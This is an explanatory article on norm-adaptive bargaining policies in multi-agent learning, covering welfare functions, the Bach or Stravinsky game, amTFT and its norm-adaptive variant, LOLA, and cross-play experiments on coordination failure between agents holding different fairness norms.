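# Norm-adaptive bargaining policies: robustness against breakdown and exposure to exploitation

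## Bargaining problems, fairness norms and breakdown

A norm-adaptive bargaining policy is a negotiating rule that lets an agent accept more than one idea of a fair division, depending on how the other side behaves. The term comes from multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning that studies several learning systems acting in the same environment, but the problem behind it is much older. Two parties who would both gain from a deal often fail to make one because each holds out for a different deal. An agent that accepts several fair divisions will fail less often. The main difficulty is that this also gives its counterpart a reason to hold out for whichever of those divisions suits the counterpart best.

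### More than one good deal

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Its examples include trade between two nations and talks between an employer and a labour union.

We need a few terms from game theory to state the problem exactly. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome; if the outcome depends on chance, the payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices, one per party, where neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. The *disagreement payoff* is the payoff a party gets if there is no deal.

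Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Choosing a side of the road to drive on lacks this conflict, because there are two good outcomes and nobody minds which one comes about. A bargaining problem also differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of failed cooperation, in which only one outcome counts as cooperating and everyone can see which it is, but each party does better by cheating. In the purest bargaining problems, the parties want to agree and nobody wants to cheat, but they prefer different agreements.

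Stastny and colleagues use a small game with this structure, Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, as their minimal example. Two people want to go to a concert together. Each chooses Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S) without knowing the other's choice, and both get zero if their choices differ. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
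| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. If both players plan to attend Bach, player 2 would lower its payoff from 1 to 0 by going to Stravinsky alone, so it goes to Bach even though it prefers Stravinsky. Both outcomes are also efficient, since switching between them helps one player and hurts the other.

If both players can see the same coin, they can also let it choose the concert. With a coin that lands on B with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* for player 1 and 2 − *p* for player 2. Every value of *p* from 0 to 1 gives an efficient outcome. If the two meet every week, taking turns gives the same average payoffs as a fair coin. As *p* rises, player 1 gains two points for each point player 2 gives up. The fairness norms differ on whether that is a good trade.

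*Breakdown* is a failure to agree that leaves both parties worse off than some available deal. In this game it means a mismatch, which leaves both players with nothing (0, 0) when either concert would have given both something.

### Three norms and where they point

A *norm*, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that lays down which division of the gains to play for, what counts as a deviation and how to respond to one. A *welfare function* expresses the first part of such a rule as a formula that ranks outcomes for the two parties together. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the payoffs and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the disagreement payoffs, both of which are zero in the running game. Three welfare functions cover most of the ground:

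- utilitarian: *u*₁ + *u*₂
- egalitarian: the smaller of *u*₁ − *d*₁ and *u*₂ − *d*₂, with the choice restricted to efficient outcomes
- Nash: (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

The last is the work of the same John Nash as the equilibrium, but the two ideas are separate. An equilibrium is a matter of what each party would do on its own account, and the Nash product ranks outcomes for the pair. Applied to the running game, the three formulas give three different answers:

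| | Both play B (4, 1) | Both play S (2, 2) | Fair coin (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (minimum) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash (product) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Allowing a biased coin does not change which option maximizes each criterion. If the coin lands on B with probability *p*, the sum of the payoffs is 4 + *p*, which is largest at *p* = 1. The minimum is player 2's payoff, 2 − *p*, which is largest at *p* = 0. The product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is largest at *p* = 1/2.

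Each answer has a respectable argument for it. The utilitarian can point out that B creates the most value, and the egalitarian that S leaves nobody with less than 2. Nash derived his product from a few conditions on the solution. The parties should not settle on a deal when another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they should do equally well. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. Given that the units of each person's payoffs carry no meaning, only the product satisfies all these conditions. Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he thought it reasonable that such people "would simply agree" to the solution. This rules out breakdown. It also assumes that both bargainers accept the same conditions, which parties with different norms do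 not.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a split at the core of bargaining theory between the Nash solution, which treats payoffs as numbers without concrete meaning, and the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, which treat them as amounts of something real, such as willingness to pay. In the running game, multiplying player 2's payoffs by three makes B give (4, 3) and S give (2, 6). This does not change player 2's preferences, and the Nash product still favours the fair coin. But the utilitarian sum now favours S, by 8 to 7, and the egalitarian formula favours a coin that lands on B four times in five, for an expected payoff of 3.6 each. A party that appeals to the sum or to the minimum is therefore assuming that a point to one player is worth a point to the other, and its counterpart may have honest grounds to dispute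 that as well.

Norms of this kind still rule out some demands. All three formulas are *impartial*, meaning that swapping the two players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a game whose two equilibria have payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers the second but cannot defend that preference on impartial grounds, because an impartial ranking must treat (15, 10) as equal to (10, 15), which is better than (1, 11) for both players.

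Impartiality narrows the choice further in a symmetric game. The standard version of Bach or Stravinsky pays (3, 2) when both players choose B and (2, 3) when both choose S. Tossing a fair coin between these outcomes gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5, which maximizes both the lower of the two expected payoffs and their product (6.25). Stastny and colleagues conclude that every impartial welfare function recommends the coin toss here. This is slightly too strong for the utilitarian function, which permits the fair toss but doesn't favor it, because the payoffs sum to 5 however the coin is weighted. Still, a utilitarian has no reason to refuse the toss, so the players can agree on it. Disagreement returns when the payoffs are asymmetric, because no compromise is then supported by everyone's principles. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, meaning that the parties,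 or the people who built and deployed them, follow inconsistent welfare functions.

Bargaining can break down even when neither player is greedy. If player 1 is a convinced utilitarian and player 2 a convinced egalitarian, player 1 plays B, player 2 plays S, and both get nothing. If they swap convictions, each favours the norm that is better for the other player, but player 1 now plays S, player 2 plays B, and both still get nothing. A stronger commitment to fairness would not help them. In *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, Birkeland and Tungodden (2013) reach a similar result in a formal model of human bargainers: two people who care strongly about fairness but differ about what is fair may fail to reach a deal.

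### Robustness and exploitability

Suppose a player has to fix its policy before it knows whom it will meet. Two properties of the policy then matter.

*Robustness* is how well a policy avoids breakdown across counterparts that follow different norms. A player 1 that always plays B earns 4 against a utilitarian and 0 against an egalitarian. If it could recognise the egalitarian and switch to S, it would earn 2 instead of 0 and be more robust. Robustness depends on the range of counterparts considered, so always playing B loses nothing if they are all utilitarians.

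*Exploitability* is how much a counterpart can gain at the policy's expense by choosing its demands with knowledge of the policy. Suppose player 1 is willing to go to either concert and would toss a coin with an equally flexible player 2, for expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). A player 2 that knows this can insist on S and get 2, gaining 0.5 while player 1 loses 1. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues identify this risk as the difference from pure coordination. When no player minds which outcome they reach, a policy loses nothing by being open to all of them, because a counterpart has nothing to gain by insisting on one.

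In game theory, "exploitability" has an established meaning that differs from the one used here. It applies to two-player zero-sum games such as heads-up poker, where one side wins what the other loses. Each side in such a game has a *value*, its average result when both play perfectly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give the usual definition of a strategy's exploitability as how much more than their game value the best possible opponent wins against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock has an exploitability of one stake per round, and a player who throws each sign with probability one third has an exploitability of zero. Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from being unbeatable, and it is zero for any equilibrium strategy.

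That guarantee does not carry over to bargaining. Always playing B is an equilibrium strategy for player 1 in the running game, but it earns 0 if player 2 plays S. The opponent's motives also differ. A poker opponent helps itself by hurting the other player, whereas a player 2 that drives player 1 down to 0 also gets 0, so we should watch what player 2 can *gain*.

Exploitability can be generalised to games that are not zero-sum. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, measures how much any single player could gain by deviating alone from a full set of strategies, one per player. The result is zero exactly when the set is a Nash equilibrium. This is a sensible measure for an algorithm that searches for equilibria, but it ignores the bargaining problem. Both playing B and both playing S score zero,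 although the players disagree about which to choose. The game's third equilibrium also scores zero. In it, player 1 plays B with probability 2/3 and player 2 plays B with probability 1/3, each randomising independently. They choose different concerts five times in nine and receive average payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3 respectively, which is worse for both than attending either concert together.

### Honest holders and strategic demanders

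A player 2 that insists on S may be an egalitarian, or it may insist because S gives it a payoff of 2 rather than 1. A *strategic demander* is a party that insists on a norm because insisting benefits it, whether or not it believes the norm is fair. An honest holder of the norm would keep insisting even if doing so no longer benefited it.

A sincere egalitarian and a strategic demander can be impossible for the other player to tell apart. Both play S, both turn down B, and both can give the same good argument about the worst-off player. This is easy in this game because an impartial norm supports each player's favourite concert, the utilitarian norm for player 1 and the egalitarian norm for player 2. A demand that no impartial norm supports, like the one for (1, 11), would expose a strategic demander, so a careful one will not make it. If player 2 insisted on B against its own interest, that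 would be decent evidence of sincerity, but such evidence may be scarce, at least among people. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments, and a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which people's judgments of fairness lean towards their own interest. They trace this bias to selective evaluation of information and find that it is an important cause of impasse. So the norm a person sincerely holds tends to be one that favours them, which is also the norm a strategic demander would invoke.

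People can also care more about seeming fair than about being fair. Rustichini and Villeval call this moral hypocrisy and argue that it depends on power and strategic considerations. *Money or morality* takes up their argument in a study of fairness ideals in bargaining.

Delegation makes a bargainer's motives even harder to judge. In a 1956 essay cited at the start of the working draft by Stastny and colleagues, Thomas Schelling imagined a house buyer acting for a board of directors that has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The buyer wins if the seller learns of this and has made no commitment of his own, but there is no sale if the seller has committed to $19,000. The agent is telling the truth about his limit, but the seller cannot learn from him whether the board chose it because it thought the price fair or because a rigid limit wins. A trained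 policy is in much the same position as the agent, since its designers fixed its demands before the negotiation began.

How firm player 1 should be known to be depends on why player 2 demands S, which the demand itself does not reveal. If player 2 will not budge from S, player 1 gets 2 by giving way and 0 by refusing, whatever player 2's motive. But a strategic player 2 chooses its demand based on what it expects player 1 to do. If it expects a refusal, it does better to play B and get 1 than to hold out for S and get 0, and player 1 then gets 4. An honest egalitarian may hold out regardless, in which case player 1's firmness leaves both players with 0.

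## What a norm-adaptive policy is and how one works

A norm-adaptive policy chooses which norm to play by based on what the other player has done so far. Player 1 cannot see why player 2 demands Stravinsky, but if the two meet every week, player 1 can see what player 2 did in earlier weeks.

### Norms and norm-adaptive policies

A *policy* is a plan that gives the next action, or the probabilities of several actions, for every possible history of observations. Stastny and colleagues use policies to define a norm exactly, with three components for each player. The *normative policies* comply with the norm, and the *punishment policies* respond to deviations. A detection rule marks each history true if a deviation calls for a response and false otherwise. A player's policy is compatible with the norm if it follows a normative policy after every history marked false and a punishment policy after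 every history marked true.

A welfare function determines the normative policies but not the other two components. In the weekly version of the running game, one norm is that both players always play B and respond to any deviation by continuing to play B. This response is a punishment because a player 2 that goes to Stravinsky alone gets 0 that week instead of 1. Another norm is the same with S in place of B. More generally, every equilibrium of a repeated game corresponds to a norm. The normative policies describe what happens while everyone complies, and the punishments make deviation unprofitable.

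A norm-adaptive policy is defined by a set of at least two norms and a function that assigns one of them to each history. After every history, the policy must do what some policy compatible with the assigned norm would do. The function must assign every norm in the set to at least one history, so listing norms that a policy never plays does not make it adaptive.

The definition is broad enough to include a policy that changes norms every third week, whatever the other player does, and one that switches to S only after a thousand missed concerts. Whether adaptiveness helps therefore depends on the function from histories to norms. Because the history is the function's only input, the policy treats an honest egalitarian and a strategic demander identically if they have acted identically.

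Norms can also govern how agents change norms. Stastny and colleagues define a *higher-order norm* as one whose normative policies are themselves norm-adaptive. One example is "each of us starts with our own favourite norm, and if they clash we toss a coin between them". Another is "if they clash, the newcomer gives way". Two agents may hold different higher-order norms, and then they also disagree about how to settle their original disagreement.

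### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Stastny and colleagues build their norm-adaptive policy from approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), an algorithm for games where players can gain by cheating, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). amTFT is based on tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Copying works there because each move is either "cooperate" or "defect". In a richer game, cooperation is a long sequence of moves, and the individual moves aren't labelled as cooperation or defection. The agent also meets its partner only once, so it has to respond to cheating within a single game.

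The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Before the game, train two pairs of policies in self-play, which means letting two learners practise against each other. In training the cooperative pair, each learner receives the sum of both players' rewards. In training the defecting pair, each receives only its own.
2. Start the game with the cooperative policy. After each move by the partner, calculate a *debit*, which is the amount the partner gained by making that move instead of the one the cooperative policy prescribes.
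3. Add the debit to a running total, and keep cooperating while the total stays below a threshold *T*.
4. When the total passes *T*, switch to the defecting policy for *k* rounds. Choose *k* so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is a number greater than 1. Then set the total back to zero and return to cooperation.

The debit for a round is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the current state of the game, *a* is the partner's actual move and *c* is the prescribed one. *Q* is the partner's expected reward from making a given move now, if both players cooperate from then on. The agent can estimate the difference by simulating the game many times from the current state, starting half the runs with *a* and half with *c*.

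Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 4 for defecting alone. A partner that defects once gains 1, so the debit is 1. Each round of punishment then lowers the partner's payoff by 2, from 3 to 1. One round is enough if α is 1.5, but the agent needs two if α is 3.

Choosing *T* and α involves trade-offs because the estimates are noisy. A higher *T* prevents punishment for estimation errors but lets a partner get away with small gains. A higher α deters cheating more strongly but makes each false accusation more damaging. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, with exact estimates and a severe enough punishment, a partner who knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. In a grid game where players can profit by taking each other's coins, two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68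 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two defectors.

Because the algorithm measures deviation in rewards rather than by comparing moves, it tolerates a partner who cooperates in a different way that leads to the same payoffs. The debit then averages zero, and the algorithm does not react. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that defected forever after the first unexpected move, and it performed almost exactly like one that always defects.

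This tolerance covers only different routes to the same division of the gains. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that every way of cooperating splits the rewards identically. They point out that without this assumption the agents would also have to settle how to share the gains, a problem they leave aside. They also note that a designer can replace the sum of rewards with another objective in training. Stastny and colleagues do this in amTFT(*w*), where *w* can be any welfare function. They also replace the defecting policy with one that minimises the other player's reward. An amTFT(*w*) agent follows a norm in the full sense, since its cooperative policy, running debit and punishment phase supply the three components. But it has only one norm, so it isn't norm-adaptive.

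### How it fails when norms differ

Suppose player 1 runs amTFT with the utilitarian function and player 2 runs it with the egalitarian one. Player 1 plays B and player 2 plays S, so both get 0. By player 1's norm, player 2 should have played B and would have got 1, so player 1 records a debit of −1. By player 2's norm, player 1 should have played S and would have got 2, so player 2 records a debit of −2. Both totals fall every week, so neither reaches the threshold. Each agent keeps playing its cooperative policy, and both get 0 for the rest of the game.

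The algorithm correctly detects no cheating here, since cheating would have to bring some gain. Stastny and colleagues agree that an agent should treat a different norm differently from a defection, but amTFT(*w*) has no separate response to a different norm. Lowering the threshold would not help either, because when player 2 keeps choosing S, the action that minimises player 2's reward is B, which player 1 is already playing.

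The opposite mistake is possible in games that combine a bargaining problem with a temptation to cheat. Stastny and colleagues designed one, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid that holds two coins at a time. The players can collect one coin only by stepping on it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the other. The sum of payoffs is highest if the players always go for the shared coin, but one of them benefits more from it. A norm that gives weight to equality therefore lets the worse-off player sometimes take its own coin. A utilitarian amTFT agent counts this as a gain from departing from the agreed plan and adds it to the player's debit. As the debit accumulates, the agent punishes a partner that was following an impartial norm in good faith. Stastny and colleagues observed their agents making this mistake.

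### Redrawing the norm

The norm-adaptive version, amTFT(*W*), takes a set *W* of welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent starts with one member of the set, which it picks either at random or from an order of preference. As the game goes on, it first checks whether the other player is simply following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from *W* and follows whichever function it draws. If not, it checks for defection and punishes any it finds, as before. Checking in this order keeps the agent from punishing a partner for having a different idea of fairness.

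In the running game, suppose both players' *W* contains the utilitarian and egalitarian functions. Player 1 starts with the utilitarian function and plays B, while player 2 starts with the egalitarian one and plays S. Each can see that its counterpart's move follows from the function it did not use itself, so both redraw independently, choosing each function with probability one half. This gives them a one-half chance of choosing the same concert. Once they match, neither has a reason to redraw, so they keep choosing that concert.

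Each mismatched week therefore has an even chance of being the last, so the players can expect 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2 mismatched weeks, counting the first. The chance that they are still mismatched after five redraws is 1 in 32. Over twenty weeks they can expect to attend about eighteen concerts together, and they are equally likely to settle on either concert. Their average weekly payoffs are then about 2.7 for player 1 and 1.35 for player 2, while two inflexible players would each have had 0.

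The randomness is necessary. If each player always responded to a clash by adopting the other's norm, player 1 would switch to S just as player 2 switched to B, and they would keep swapping norms every week without ever agreeing.

Only one player has to be flexible. If player 2's set contains only the egalitarian function, player 1 still has an even chance of matching it at every redraw, and the expected number of mismatched weeks is still 2. But they now always settle on Stravinsky, and each player averages about 1.8 over twenty weeks.

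The search takes longer when the sets are larger. Suppose player 1 accepts *m* norms and player 2 accepts *n*, with *c* in common, and any two different norms clash visibly in one round. If both players draw uniformly from their sets, they pick the same norm with probability *c* ÷ (*mn*), so players who start mismatched spend an average of *mn* ÷ *c* rounds mismatched. For two identical pairs of norms, that is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, as before. For two sets of ten with one norm in common, the average is 100 rounds, and players whose sets have nothing in common never reach agreement. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with a large set should give more weight to the norms its counterpart is more likely to accept.

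One round may also not be enough to tell norms apart. If player 2 believes in taking turns and starts with Bach, it looks like a utilitarian in the first week and clashes with a utilitarian player 1 only in the second. Two players who believe in taking turns can choose different composers every week if one starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky. They have the same welfare function but different policies, so redrawing the function would help only by chance.

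### Which norms belong in the set

Every extra norm can slow the search, so designers need a reason to add one, and they can use impartiality to rule some out. In the game with equilibria (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function supports player 2's demand for (1, 11). If *W* contains only impartial functions, player 1 finds no norm that matches the demand and does not redraw. It continues to play for (15, 10), and player 2 forgoes 10 points in every round it holds out.

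Several reasonable norms pass this test. Besides the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions, Stastny and colleagues discuss the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal. In the running game those maximums are 4 and 2, and the fair coin gives each player three quarters of their own maximum. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore agree in this game, so one entry in *W* can cover both.

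Adding further conditions does not narrow the choice to one solution, because each solution violates a principle that another satisfies. One such principle is that making an outcome more valuable should leave neither player worse off. Suppose player 2's payoff when both play S rises from 2 to 4, and nothing else changes. With a shared coin available, the four solutions change as follows.

| | Both playing S pays (2, 2) | Both playing S pays (2, 4) |
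|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Egalitarian | 2, 2 | 2.8, 2.8 |
| Nash | 3, 1.5 | 2.33, 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3, 1.5 | 2.8, 2.8 |

Player 1 loses from the improvement under every solution except the egalitarian one. (Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also has this property, but the drop from 3 to 2.8 violates the principle as they state it.) But the egalitarian solution requires comparing the two players' payoffs, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not. Counterparts may disagree about whether such comparisons are meaningful, so an agent has reason to accept more than one norm.

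### Earlier versions of the idea

In effect, amTFT(*W*) searches for an overlap between what two agents will accept. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) is an early formal treatment of agreement through overlapping sets. Its agents can communicate and make binding promises. Each submits an *offer group*, a set of joint moves it is willing to carry out. The deal is the set of joint moves in every agent's group. If it contains several, a fair arbiter picks one and everyone must comply. If the groups don't overlap, each agent makes a move it chose in advance.

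In the running game, two agents that each offer both Bach and Stravinsky would leave the choice to the arbiter and get expected payoffs of (3, 1.5) without missing a concert. An amTFT(*W*) agent finds the overlap by trial and error and misses concerts when it guesses wrong, but it needs neither an arbiter nor binding promises.

The sets also differ in what they contain. Rosenschein and Genesereth assume that an agent willing to accept a payoff will also accept any higher payoff for itself, so player 1's offer group would always include Bach. A set of norms need not have this property. If player 1's only norm is egalitarian, player 1 will hold out for a payoff of 2 even when it could get 4.

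Rosenschein and Genesereth also noticed a weakness in their scheme. In the battle of the sexes, an older name for Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that expects its partner to accept both outcomes does better by offering only its own favourite. As a remedy, they proposed composite offers, in which an agent offers a lottery between the two outcomes as a package that its partner must match exactly for any deal to go through. A partner that offers only its favourite then gets no deal. This protects the agent but makes it less flexible, because it now accepts only the lottery.

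Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, proposed a method for agents that must coordinate repeatedly while pursuing a longer plan. He adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the description of the world that the agents use for planning. They can then work out how likely they are to coordinate soon, how much they would lose by failing, and whether to avoid the coordination problem altogether. Boutilier's method dealt with pure coordination, and Stastny and colleagues describe amTFT(*W*) as a more general variant of it.

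amTFT(*W*) lacks this last option, which can matter. Suppose player 2 could stay at home each week for a guaranteed payoff of 1. If it has not yet matched with player 1 and only one concert remains, choosing at random has an expected payoff of 0.75 (a quarter chance of 1 and a quarter chance of 2), so it should stay at home. With twenty concerts left, the expected average from going out is about 1.43 a week, so going out is better.

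### What the method takes for granted

Player 1 must know player 2's payoffs to calculate a debit. Stastny and colleagues assume that both agents share a correct model of the game, including each other's rewards, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic because parties often have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. The risk from dishonest disclosure is greatest for norms that compare payoffs between players, because player 2 could get a utilitarian player 1 to accept Stravinsky by exaggerating its own payoffs enough.

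The agent also depends on a finite list of welfare functions that its designers wrote by hand, so it cannot recognise a norm they left out, however reasonable. If a partner following such a norm makes gains that the agent's current norm does not allow, the agent will treat the gains as defection and punish the partner, just as amTFT(*w*) would. The rule for switching between norms is also fixed, so the agent does not learn from experience when to switch. Nor can it argue with its partner about which norm suits the case. Stastny and colleagues propose training agents that can deliberate together over the conditions a fair solution should satisfy.

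Some disagreements are about facts rather than welfare functions. Two utilitarians can still go to different concerts if one of them believes the Bach performance has an even chance of being cancelled. That player estimates the total payoff at 2.5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky. Redrawing from a list of fairness norms does not address their disagreement, which is about whether the Bach concert will take place.

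## What experiments with norm-adaptive agents found

Stastny and colleagues tested amTFT(*W*) alongside two algorithms that cannot switch norms, and presented the results at two workshops of the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The agents were very small. Those running amTFT had a memory of 16 units and layers of 32 or 64 units, and some of the others were short tables of probabilities. The experiments are therefore an early demonstration of the idea and provide little evidence about how large modern systems would bargain.

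### Four games and two algorithms

The four games differ in whether players can gain by cheating and whether they have more than one fair way to cooperate. The last column gives the payoffs that Stastny and colleagues count as a complete failure to cooperate.

| Game | Temptation to cheat | Competing fair outcomes | Failure payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | no | −3, −3 |
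| Iterated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | no | yes | 0, 0 |
| Coin Game | yes | no | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | yes | yes | 0, 0 |

In the second game, the Coin Game, the same two players interact repeatedly. A red player and a blue player move around a grid and pick up coins of either colour. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both do best if each takes only coins of its own colour. If both take every coin they can, their gains and losses cancel out on average. The bargaining version has a shared coin and a private one, and an agent can punish its partner by waiting, which stops either of them from collecting anything.

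One of the algorithms, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit norm. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published it in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner also takes into account how its own adjustment will change what its partner learns next. If each player's policy has a single parameter θ, player 1's update is

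θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the players' expected total payoffs, and δ and η set the size of the steps. The first addition is the step an ordinary learner would take. In the second, the last factor measures how a change in player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns, and the factor before it measures how much a change in player 2's policy affects player 1's expected payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the second addition can lead both learners to reward cooperation, because doing so teaches the partner to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues calculated the values exactly in the two matrix games and estimated them from sampled play in the two coin games.

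The other algorithm without norm-switching was amTFT(*w*), which they trained with two welfare functions, one utilitarian and one *inequity-averse*. The inequity-averse function is the sum of the payoffs minus β times the gap between the players' cumulative rewards. In a single round of the running example, it gives 5 − 3β for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, so Stravinsky scores higher if β is above 1/3.

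They also simplified the debit, the amount a partner gains by departing from the agreed plan. Long simulations made the estimates so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened. The agents therefore compared only the immediate rewards from the partner's actual move and from the cooperative move.

### Self-play, cross-play and the score

*Self-play* here means testing agents with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play* means testing them with agents that trained separately. Agents that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with other partners, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains for games in which the players share all their interests. Cross-play is closer to the situation that concerns Stastny and colleagues, in which two companies independently build negotiating systems that first meet after deployment. The researchers divided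 cross-play into pairs of agents with the same welfare function and pairs with different ones.

LOLA agents have no welfare function, so Stastny and colleagues grouped them by the outcomes they reached in self-play. This worked poorly in the bargaining Coin Game, where nearly all agents learned something close to an egalitarian division. Those labelled "utilitarian" were only slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome than the rest.

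Comparing results across games requires a common scale, but choosing one welfare function as the scale would take sides in the disagreement under study. Stastny and colleagues instead score a pair of policies π by whichever norm rates it best:

score(π) = max over *w* in *W* of [*w*(π) − *w*(π_d)] ÷ [max *w* − *w*(π_d)]

*W* is the set of welfare functions used in the experiment, π_d is the policy pair that represents failure, and max *w* is the highest value of *w* that any pair can reach. Suppose *W* contains the utilitarian and egalitarian functions. In the running game, always meeting at Bach scores 5/5 = 1 by the utilitarian function, always meeting at Stravinsky scores 2/2 = 1 by the egalitarian function, and never meeting scores 0. A fair coin scores only 0.9, because *W* does not include the Nash function, which would score it higher.

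Stastny and colleagues excluded some training runs from the comparison. In the running game, agents trained on the utilitarian function sometimes learned to meet at Stravinsky, and these were discarded. This is reasonable for testing what happens when norms differ, since these agents were not following the norm they were supposed to represent. But it makes the training look more reliable than it was, and it removed agents that would probably have coordinated well with inequity-averse partners. In the bargaining Coin Game, they discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent became competent at collecting any of the coins. They also chose the training settings that gave the best results in self-play, so the self-play scores are somewhat inflated as a baseline.

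### Agents with fixed norms

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the two bargaining games, scores fell sharply when the agents had different welfare functions. Scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function, perhaps because they had still learned different policies. LOLA in the bargaining Coin Game was an exception, because the two groups of agents were so similar that pairing them across groups lowered scores little further.

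Nobody gave the LOLA agents any principles, so a clash of principles cannot explain their failures in the running game. In self-play, some pairs learned to meet at Bach and others at Stravinsky. A simpler learner that follows only its own payoff shows how this can happen. Suppose player 1 plays B with probability *x* and player 2 plays B with probability *y*. Player 1 gains by raising *x* if *y* is above 1/3, and player 2 gains by raising *y* if *x* is above 2/3. A pair that starts with both at 0.9 moves towards Bach, and a pair that starts with both at 0.2 moves towards Stravinsky. If half of all pairs end up at each concert, two agents from randomly chosen pairs will miss each other half the time.

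This affects how much the LOLA results support the argument about normative disagreement. They show that separately trained agents can adopt incompatible solutions, but the cause may simply be the starting point of training. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version of the game, where a fair coin toss is acceptable to everyone. The amTFT(*w*) results are better evidence because the designers deliberately gave those agents different norms.

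### Agents that accept both norms

Stastny and colleagues then gave some of the amTFT agents both welfare functions and let them choose between the two again at random after a clash. In the running game, coordination failed only when the two agents' acceptance sets, the norms each was willing to follow, did not overlap. All other pairings came close to an efficient outcome.

This is a mild test, though, because it includes only two norms. An agent can accept the utilitarian norm, the inequity-averse norm or both, which gives nine ordered pairings, only two of which have no overlap. An adaptive agent, which accepts both norms, shares a norm with every possible partner, so the experiment could not show how it fares against a partner whose norm it does not accept. The experiment also did not test a long search, because two agents choosing between two norms usually match well within the 20 rounds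 of an episode.

The bargaining Coin Game gave a less tidy result. The cells below show the cross-play scores, with the first player's acceptance set in the rows and the second player's in the columns. (This is the natural reading, although the original table does not label the players.)

| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
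| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two pairings with conflicting fixed norms have very different scores, 0.12 and 0.92. Stastny and colleagues do not explain this, but the rules of the game suggest a reason. One player benefits more than the other from the shared coin. If that player is utilitarian, it punishes an inequity-averse partner for taking the partner's own coin, and both collect very little.

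If the norms are swapped, the second player is a utilitarian that keeps going for the shared coin even though it gets the smaller benefit. It takes less than the first player's norm allows, so it has no debit and the first player has no reason to punish it.

The adaptive agents' scores fit this explanation. In the pairing that scored 0.12, giving the first player both norms raises the score to 0.91, while giving the second player both raises it only to 0.69. On this account, the first player does the punishing, and once it accepts both norms, it checks whether the norms differ before it looks for defection. If only the second player is adaptive, it may start with the inequity-averse norm and be punished before it switches.

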